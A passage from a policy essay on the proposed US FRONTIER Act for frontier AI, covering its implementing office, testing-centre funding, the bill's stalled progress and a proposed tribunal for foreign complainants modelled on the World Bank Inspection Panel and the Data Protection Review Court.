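Another post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, notes that a single line in the Act's definitions creates the office that would run the system. The commerce secretary would appoint its head. Rasser wants a more independent agency, with fixed terms for its leaders, a 30-day review before each release, and milder remedies such as a patch or extra monitoring. He cites proposals to give the government's existing testing centre $100 million a year. The centre has had about $30 million in total since 2024 and employs roughly 30 people.

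A government could defeat such a system by underfunding it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that, under another proposal for mandatory testing, developers could release a model if the testers missed their deadline. Publishing the criteria is also risky, because developers can then train their models to pass the test.

The bill went to two House committees on 23 July and had gone no further by September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Committee approval might not have helped quickly, since none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version and said that the text would follow, according to a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The original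 bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### A place for foreigners to complain

A complaints body could give the Kenyan hospital a right to an answer, which the FRONTIER Act does not. The World Bank has had such a body, the Inspection Panel, since 1993. People who believe a bank project has harmed them can ask the panel to investigate whether the bank broke its own rules. The panel reports to the bank's board but cannot award compensation. An AI version could let foreign customers and injured people challenge a licensed company's conduct, and it could order compensation if the licence required the company to pay.

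The United States has already created a tribunal for foreigners in another field. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on transferring personal data to America, partly because Europeans had no adequate remedy against American surveillance. Two years later President Biden set up the Data Protection Review Court. Europeans complain through a national data authority, and the court can order intelligence agencies to correct a violation. But it does not tell people whether the agencies spied on them, and a later president could abolish the court by order.

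An AI tribunal would have similar weaknesses. Officials could withhold evidence as secret, or the producer state could appoint sympathetic members and give them too little staff. In an emergency, the tribunal would also have to let officials act before it heard complaints, or its safeguards might delay the withdrawal of a dangerous model. Europeans got their court because American companies needed their data and a European judge could stop the transfers. Kenya could not make a comparable threat alone, so it would need to bargain with other customers as a group.
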